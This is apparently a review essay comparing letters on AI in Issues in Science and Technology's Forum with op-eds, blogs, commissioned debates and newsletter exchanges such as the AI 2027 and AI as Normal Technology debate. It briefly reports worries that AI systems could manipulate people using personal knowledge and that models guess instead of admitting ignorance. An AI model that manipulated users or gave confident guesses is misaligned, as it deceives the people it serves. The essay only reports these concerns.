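There is also American evidence, though it concerns researchers who study AI, not those who use it. In *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*, Walter, Ophir and colleagues found that US adults viewed AI scientists less favorably than scientists in general, but that opinion of AI scientists was less politicized.

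#### Measuring productivity

A senior program scientist at Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic research funder, suggested an agenda for the proposed forums. Writing a credible paper used to take enough work that the number of papers someone wrote was at least a rough guide to how much research they had done. AI makes a plausible paper easy to write, while experiments, replication and peer review remain slow, so paper counts increasingly measure how much text someone can produce.

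The writer proposed judging productivity by "well-supported" knowledge and by how far others can build on it. A claim is well supported if other researchers can see enough of its evidence, methods, reasoning and origins to inspect, challenge, reproduce and extend it, though it may still be wrong. Funders, universities and journals would review and credit datasets, software and methods as works in their own right. The writer gave particular weight to reuse because using a dataset or method tests it in a way that citing it does not.

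Of the four letters, this one improves the essay most because it names the decision the forums should reach and the institutions that would have to carry it out. But it does not explain how to measure reuse, and the Kennewick writer's argument applies to it too. If promotions depended on reuse, researchers would arrange for colleagues, or AI agents, to rerun their code. Rewarding reuse would also favor fields whose data are easy to share over fields that rely on, say, confidential interviews with patients. Reviewers could avoid some of these problems by examining a few works closely, though this would take considerable time.

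### Data about bodies (2025–2026)

In "The Measured Body" (Fall 2025), Mona Sloane, Abigail Z. Jacobs and Emanuel Moss criticized datasets of human bodies and movements that represent only a narrow range of people. They traced part of the problem to old measurements of white male cadavers. They proposed a large, more varied collection of motion-capture data (recordings of how bodies move) and imagined a mobile unit to gather it.

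In *Flipping the Data Collection Script*, from Issues in Science and Technology, a journalist who researches how organizations use data accepted this diagnosis. She or he conceded that privacy is not always a sufficient objection, since people whom faulty software misjudges may want better data about bodies like theirs. But the journalist asked whose products the new data would serve, quoting the essay's admission that companies "stand to benefit the most." Some members of minority groups had already criticized a national genetic project meant to include them. The journalist preferred the approach of the Indigenous Data Sovereignty movement, in which communities decide whether to allow any data collection and what anyone may build with the data.

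This letter could be an extension or a rebuttal, depending on how many communities would agree to take part. If the writer is right, the mobile unit could still go wherever people invited it, so the proposal would need only an extra condition. But communities could also refuse, and if many did, the dataset would have the same gaps as the old ones. Neither the writer nor, apparently, anyone else has asked communities whether they would agree.

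### Earlier letters (2020–2025)

The 2020 letter in Issues in Science and Technology's *Future of Artificial Intelligence* almost entirely endorses Justine Cassell's argument that people choose what AI becomes and that pursuing autonomy distracts from collaboration. Its writer, the chief technology officer of a language technology firm, adds two examples of collaborative systems from the writer's own field, a spoken guide to procedures for astronauts and a coach built into sports glasses. Much of the letter retells Cassell's research. In one experiment, schoolchildren discussed a science project with virtual children who differed only in dialect, and had better discussions when the virtual child spoke their home dialect. Cassell's team later found that rapport, not dialect itself, made the difference.

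In *A Tool With Limitations* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2024), two retired professors responded to a group of essays called "An AI Society." A computer scientist at Southern Methodist University cited studies in which generative AI cut writing time by 40%, raised customer service staff's productivity by 14% and helped programmers finish a task 55.8% faster, but also cited an estimate that models gave false information between 3% and 27% of the time. In late 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis used a different measure and found that leading models guessed on 4% to 59% of the questions they could not answer correctly.

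A bioengineer at the University of Maryland noted that scientists and policymakers had restricted the release of modified organisms and the editing of human germ cells, but that nothing similar gave society time to understand AI. The comparison is useful, though the restrictions on genetic engineering have not delayed all its products. In the same season's Forum in *Issues in Science and Technology*, Vivian Zhong, a doctoral student at Stanford, welcomed how quickly gene-edited foods had reached the market. Early caution evidently did not prevent later use, which strengthens the case for caution with AI. However, restrictions on AI would be harder to enforce because anyone can copy software.

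That Forum also contained an early version of Marcum's warning. Dennis Yi Tenen of Columbia University, responding to Jill Walker Rettberg's essay on AI and cultural narratives, predicted that future models would train mainly on machine-written text and respond poorly to anything new. He called this overfitting, a term that usually means fitting one set of examples too closely. Unlike Marcum, he had no doubt that human creativity would survive, and he pointed out that chess had become livelier after computers learned to play it.

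In *A Vision for Centering Workers in Technology Development*, Ballantyne, Forlizzi and Weise (2024) argued that publicly funded research on AI and automation must include workers, through their unions, because workers know their jobs and what they need. In one of two supportive replies, Liz Shuler described the AFL-CIO Technology Institute, which she had created, without mentioning that Ballantyne was its director.

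Jyotishi also agreed but doubted that the plan would work without further spending, because researchers lack the skills, incentives and resources to collaborate with workers. He supported the essay's proposed National Science Foundation program, named three existing programs that it could adapt, and suggested starting with pilots. Nathalie Guay, who directs a Quebec institute on inequality, had made a similar point in 2024, that researchers often expected community groups to contribute their own resources before they could join a project.

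### Additions and endorsements

An addition is most useful when someone could test it or carry it out. The table gives the clearest cases.

| Letter | What it adds | How to test it or carry it out |
|---|---|---|
| Preprints, 2026 | A prediction that AI-written papers will degrade later models | Train identical models with and without recent papers, and compare them |
| Medicare, 2026 | A claim that people adapt to AI screening | Compare medical records in the six states with records elsewhere |
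| Trust, 2026 | A prediction that unreliable AI-assisted research will reduce trust | Track public trust alongside the share of findings that other researchers can replicate |
| Productivity, 2026 | A new standard for judging research | Have one funder use it for a round of grants |
| Data about bodies, 2026 | A condition that communities decide first | Consult them before building the mobile unit |
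| Workers (Jyotishi), 2025 | Funding to prepare researchers to work with unions | Run pilots through existing federal programs |

Shuler's letter and the letter on Cassell's essay mainly endorse the essays they respond to. An endorsement can still matter when its writer controls something the proposal needs. Ballantyne and her coauthors wanted researchers to work with unions, and Shuler leads a federation of 60 unions.

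## How the letters compare with op-eds, blogs and edited exchanges

People also argue with one another about AI policy in newspapers, trade journals, commissioned debates and newsletters. These formats differ from the Forum in how soon a response appears, who selects it, how much room it has for evidence, whether the original author answers, and whether readers of the original will find it. Oren Etzioni's work allows a fairly direct comparison, because he wrote about the risks and regulation of AI for four publications between 2016 and 2018, and his critics responded differently in each.

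### One author in four formats

In 2016 Etzioni argued in *MIT Technology Review* that experts did not consider superintelligent AI a threat to humanity. He was disputing the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* used surveys of AI researchers. Etzioni's own survey asked only when superintelligence would arrive, and 67.5% of respondents chose "more than 25 years," which he described as beyond the foreseeable horizon.

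In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, the political scientist Allan Dafoe and the computer scientist Stuart Russell replied that Etzioni had not asked anyone whether AI was a threat. Bostrom had asked the 100 most cited AI researchers, and more than half of those who answered saw at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would be bad or extremely bad for humanity. Russell had taken Etzioni's survey and chosen "more than 25 years", but he still thought the risk serious, so his answer was a counterexample to Etzioni's reading of the results.

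Etzioni's response, from November 2, 2016, is on the same page. He apologized for quoting an anonymous researcher who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump. He also listed three points he thought everyone agreed on, including that scientists should assess AI risk using data, and said his article had offered "unique data." He did not defend the step from "more than 25 years away" to "not a threat," Dafoe and Russell's main target, but readers can at least see that he had the chance to.

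In the 2017 exchange in *Issues*, Wendell Wallach's letter criticized the Etzionis, father and son, for leaving out bias and privacy, and no author's reply followed. Wallach did not discuss their essay's proposal for AI Guardians, although it had been public for a year. The University of Washington's computer science department had reported in August 2016 that the Etzionis were proposing such guardians in *Communications of the ACM*, a magazine for computing professionals (UW CSE, 2016).

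In September 2017, soon after the essay against regulating AI as a whole, Etzioni proposed three rules for AI in a *New York Times* op-ed. An AI system must obey the laws that apply to humans, disclose that it is not human, and not keep or reveal confidential information without the source's explicit approval. In *How to Regulate Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard (2017) responded with a letter of about 150 words, sent to the newspaper on September 2, the date he gives for the op-ed. He accepted the first two rules but thought the third too weak. He wrote that AI systems would need to know a great deal about people to be useful to them, and that this knowledge would also let the systems manipulate them. He wanted people to control how their information was used, which would require disclosure of what AI systems are for and how they work.

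The *Times* did not print the letter, and Hibbard put it on his own website. His reply came faster than any in the Forum and proposed a specific improvement to one rule, but few readers of the op-ed probably saw it.

Etzioni made his fullest proposal in December 2018 in *Point*, one half of a debate in Communications of the ACM about whether to regulate AI. He would leave research alone and have existing agencies regulate applications, such as cars and medical devices. He kept the three rules from the op-ed and added two more, a ban on AI weapons and a requirement that AI not increase existing bias. Wallach had complained in his letter a year earlier that the subject of bias was missing, but it is unclear whether this influenced Etzioni, who did not cite the letter and could have picked up the subject in many other places.

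O'Sullivan and Thierer (2018) argued the other half of the debate in the three-page *Counterpoint*. According to the Communications of the ACM summary, they wanted the governing policy to be "permissionless innovation", which usually means that people may try out a new technology without first getting approval. Their proposal gave readers a choice between two policies, whereas Wallach had mostly listed what the Etzionis left out. Etzioni's half does not respond to O'Sullivan and Thierer, but he and Thierer presented their opposing views together in a Communications of the ACM (2018) video.

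### Two replies to one essay

In *The Limits of Data* (Issues in Science and Technology, Winter 2024), the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen argued that institutions make information portable by removing its context, so large datasets favor whatever many different people can record in the same way. He added that every system of categories serves somebody's interests, and that policymakers and AI developers who aim at measurable targets may overlook what is hard to measure, such as whether students become more thoughtful.

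The Forum letter, *The Bondage of Data Tyranny*, appeared one issue later. Its writer, a senior research associate at the Rockefeller University, offered thoughts that "complement" Nguyen's essay. The writer's only reservation was that society needs some arbitrary thresholds, such as a voting age. Nguyen had used the same example and had not suggested abolishing the voting age.

The writer then attributed the passion for numbers to a taste for practical, measurable facts that America's founders took from John Locke, and to digital databases, which reduce everything to 1s and 0s. The database explanation fails because a computer stores a professor's written comments in 1s and 0s as easily as it stores a grade. Nguyen's point was that nobody can average the comments. He also traced the problem to a time long before computers, when centralized bureaucracies stopped measuring land by how much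 could support a family and began counting acres.

Stephen Downes (2024) quoted Nguyen's two main principles and disputed both in *The Limits of Data*, a one-paragraph post on his education blog. He thought that data lose their context only if "data" means information combined from many people in many situations, and that detailed data about one person in one situation keep it. Instead of sorting people into categories, he suggested collecting every type of data and looking for patterns.

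Downes added that he did not really disagree with Nguyen, but he was much more direct than the letter writer and made clear which sentences he rejected. His first objection is mostly about the meaning of a word, since Nguyen was discussing data that institutions collect on a large scale. The second is better. Nguyen wrote that thousands of written comments would be nearly unusable to an administrator, but a language model can now summarize them in minutes. Somebody would still have to tell the model what to look for, and Nguyen's question about whose interests that serves would remain. Neither page includes an answer from him.

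### Commissioned debates and the right of reply

*Boston Review*, an American magazine of politics and ideas, arranges its debates in advance. For "The AI We Deserve," in December 2024, it published a long article by the technology critic Evgeny Morozov, eight responses from ten people, and a closing reply from Morozov. The respondents included the musician Brian Eno, Taiwan's former digital minister Audrey Tang and the computer scientist Terry Winograd.

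Morozov objected to the idea that intelligence consists of solving problems set in advance. He gave the contrasting example of a Stone Age wanderer who picks up a stone, notices that it might make a spearhead, and can use it for something else if the spearhead goes wrong. He had built a language-learning app in a similar way, by experimenting with three AI services. But he thought commercial AI treated its users as isolated consumers, and he wanted public alternatives backed by a political movement.

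In *Trust Issues* (2024), the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders accepted much of Morozov's criticism of corporate control. They denied that it was a reason to reject the pursuit of goals, and pointed out that his app had a goal, which was learning a language. This is a fair point, although Morozov had said that he started by playing with the tools, not by looking for the most efficient way to study.

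Their response runs to about 1,200 words, more than twice the 500 that *Issues* suggests for a letter. They cite test scores, criticize Meta's supposedly open models and give two examples of models developed outside large companies, BLOOM and Singapore's SEA-LION. They also propose that governments invest in AI as public infrastructure. Within 500 words, they would have had to leave out either the criticism or the proposal.

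The debate later continued at Stanford, where Morozov spoke with Tang and Winograd, and another respondent, Brian Merchant, moderated. In *The AI We Deserve?*, an account of the event, an attendee also objected that Morozov had not fully explained why the alternatives he admired had failed or stayed marginal. The drawback of such a well-organized debate is that the editors choose the critics. The Medicare letter writer, who gave no job title, would probably not have been invited.

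A journal can use its letters section to give authors a right of reply without commissioning anything. *PMLA*, the journal of the Modern Language Association, accepts letters of up to 1,000 words and offers the authors they discuss a chance to respond. In *AI and the Human* (Goodlad and Dimock, 2021), Lauren Goodlad criticized a column in which Wai Chee Dimock had cited a start-up's prediction that AI would write better screenplays than people within five years. Dimock thanked her, agreed about the social harms of algorithms and recommended more speakers for the association's meetings, but did not return to the prediction. The exchange was much slower than at *Issues*, with the letter and reply coming out 11 months after the column.

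### A debate between newsletters

In April 2025 two groups published influential and very different accounts of the future of AI. "AI as Normal Technology," by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor and published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compared AI to electricity and the internet, which changed society gradually. "AI 2027," by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, described a scenario in which AI systems automate AI research and quickly become superintelligent.

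That summer, the AI Futures Project answered Narayanan and Kapoor in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, which disputed six of their claims and quoted long passages before responding to them. Narayanan and Kapoor had argued, for example, that AI spreads slowly where mistakes are dangerous, and had cited a hospital tool for predicting sepsis that missed two thirds of cases. The AI Futures Project replied that the most aggressive users, not the most cautious, would set the pace, and cited a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. It also called Narayanan and Kapoor "maybe 75% allies."

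Narayanan and Kapoor answered on September 9 in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They thought the criticism "mostly talks past us" and declined to answer it point by point. But they conceded that they could have been much more explicit about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Their critics considered this the central issue, and the original paper had hardly discussed it. The exchange led them to explain a premise that readers of the paper could easily have missed. They expected the main limits to come from outside the systems, in the work of building and deploying them, so better technical design could not remove those limits.

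They also wrote that moderated conversations were more productive than "Substack rebuttals and counter-rebuttals." The next step, a joint article, began in person at a two-day workshop in July, organized by Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Members of both groups had looked there for strong disagreements about the near future and found none. Nicholas Carlini, an AI researcher, drafted the article, and the others revised it until it represented their views. The finished article, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), appeared on November 12.

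The article lists eleven points of agreement. Several are policies, including independent audits of AI developers, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. Both sides agreed that AI should not control critical systems, but they disagreed about the longer term. The three "AI 2027" contributors gave 2030, 2033 and 2035 as their median dates for AI that could do virtually everything people can, two to four years later than their estimates in April. Narayanan and Kapoor expected people to outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least 50 years.

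The first rebuttal took about three months, as long as a typical Forum letter. Blogs can be much faster. In *New article from Oren Etzioni*, a reader responded to a later Etzioni article the week it came out. But the "AI 2027" debate went further than any in the Forum, mainly because the participants kept replying and had a workshop, an organizer and an editor to help them, which most bloggers, including Downes, cannot expect.

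Newsletters also let anyone comment, including people whom an editor looking for experts would probably not think to ask. Under the AI Futures Project's post, for example, someone who had taught adults to ride motorcycles challenged the argument that people learn to drive quickly because they need little data. The commenter wrote that learners steer in counterintuitive ways that nobody has shown them, so they may already have much of the skill.

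| Format | Time to the response | Who selected it | Length | Original author's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Issues* Forum letters | Usually about three months | Editors | About 500 words | None found |
| *MIT Technology Review*, 2016 | Same year | Editors | About 900 words | Yes, on the same page |
| *Communications of the ACM*, 2018 | Same issue | Editors | Three pages | In a joint video |
| *PMLA*, 2021 | 11 months | Editor | Up to 1,000 words | Yes |
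| Downes's blog, 2024 | Same year | Downes | One paragraph | None on the page |
| *Boston Review*, 2024 | Same issue | Editors, by invitation | About 1,200 words in one case | Yes |
| Newsletters, 2025 | About three months | The critics themselves | Several thousand words | Yes, then a joint article |

On these measures the Forum does poorly. It is no faster than a long newsletter post, it gives critics less room than most of the other formats do, and its editors choose which letters to print and don't require the author to reply. Its main advantage is its contributors. The newsletter debate was largely among computer scientists and AI forecasters, and their joint article recommends audits without discussing who in a government agency would have time to read the results. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement lawyer, raised that sort of problem in her letter on buying AI. The Forum also keeps letters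 with the journal's print and online volumes, whereas Hibbard's letter is kept on a personal website.

### Whether readers and officials notice the letters

A Forum page names the essay under discussion at the top, but readers looking for the letters about an essay get less help. Nguyen's essay ends by recommending "our lively Forum section" in general and does not name the letter about the essay. In *Boston Review*, by contrast, a single contents page lists Morozov's article, the responses and his reply. Newsletters are not always better than *Issues*. *At a glance*, Narayanan and Kapoor's guide to their essays, lists their answer to critics but not the AI Futures Project's post.

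*Issues* sometimes revives old essays on AI when the subject is in the news, which would be a natural occasion to bring back the letters too. Three such items list only the essays:

- In June 2019, *Limiting AI Weapons, With Care* recommended the Etzionis' essay to readers interested in autonomous weapons. It did not mention Wallach's letter, which disputed the essay's section on weapons.
- In November 2025, *To Guide AI's Impact, Seek Input From Workers* recommended the essay on workers by Amanda Ballantyne, Jodi Forlizzi and Crystal Weise. It attributed the argument to Ballantyne, Forlizzi and Liz Shuler, who had written one of the letters. Shuler thus received credit for an essay she did not write, while the item left out the letter that she did.
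- In February 2026, Issues in Science and Technology recommended the collection "An AI Society" without the letters responding to it.

There is no known evidence that any of the letters changed a law, a regulation or a government purchase, and the three news items mention no such effect. Any influence of this kind would be hard to detect, since an official who changed her mind after reading a letter would have little reason to record it.

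Official consultations reach policymakers more directly, but they often have no effect. In *Lost in Translation*, Susan Ariel Aaronson and Michael Moreno (2025) examined how three governments asked the public about AI. Australia received 510 submissions, the United States 326 and Colombia 73. Aaronson and Moreno judged that none of the three governments was truly responsive to what people told it.

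The American agency asked nine main questions with 52 sub-questions, and its final report did not show how the answers affected its conclusions. Colombia accepted comments for little more than a week and published its final plan six days later. The ministry told Aaronson and Moreno that it had incorporated relevant contributions, but the plan kept the draft's structure and content and identified no changes. Australia did better. It took more than five months to respond, linked its decision to set up a temporary expert group on AI safeguards to public comments, and addressed suggestions from the software company Salesforce, an insurance association and an anonymous individual. Aaronson and Moreno's verdict therefore seems too harsh for Australia, though the expert group operated only until September 30, 2024.
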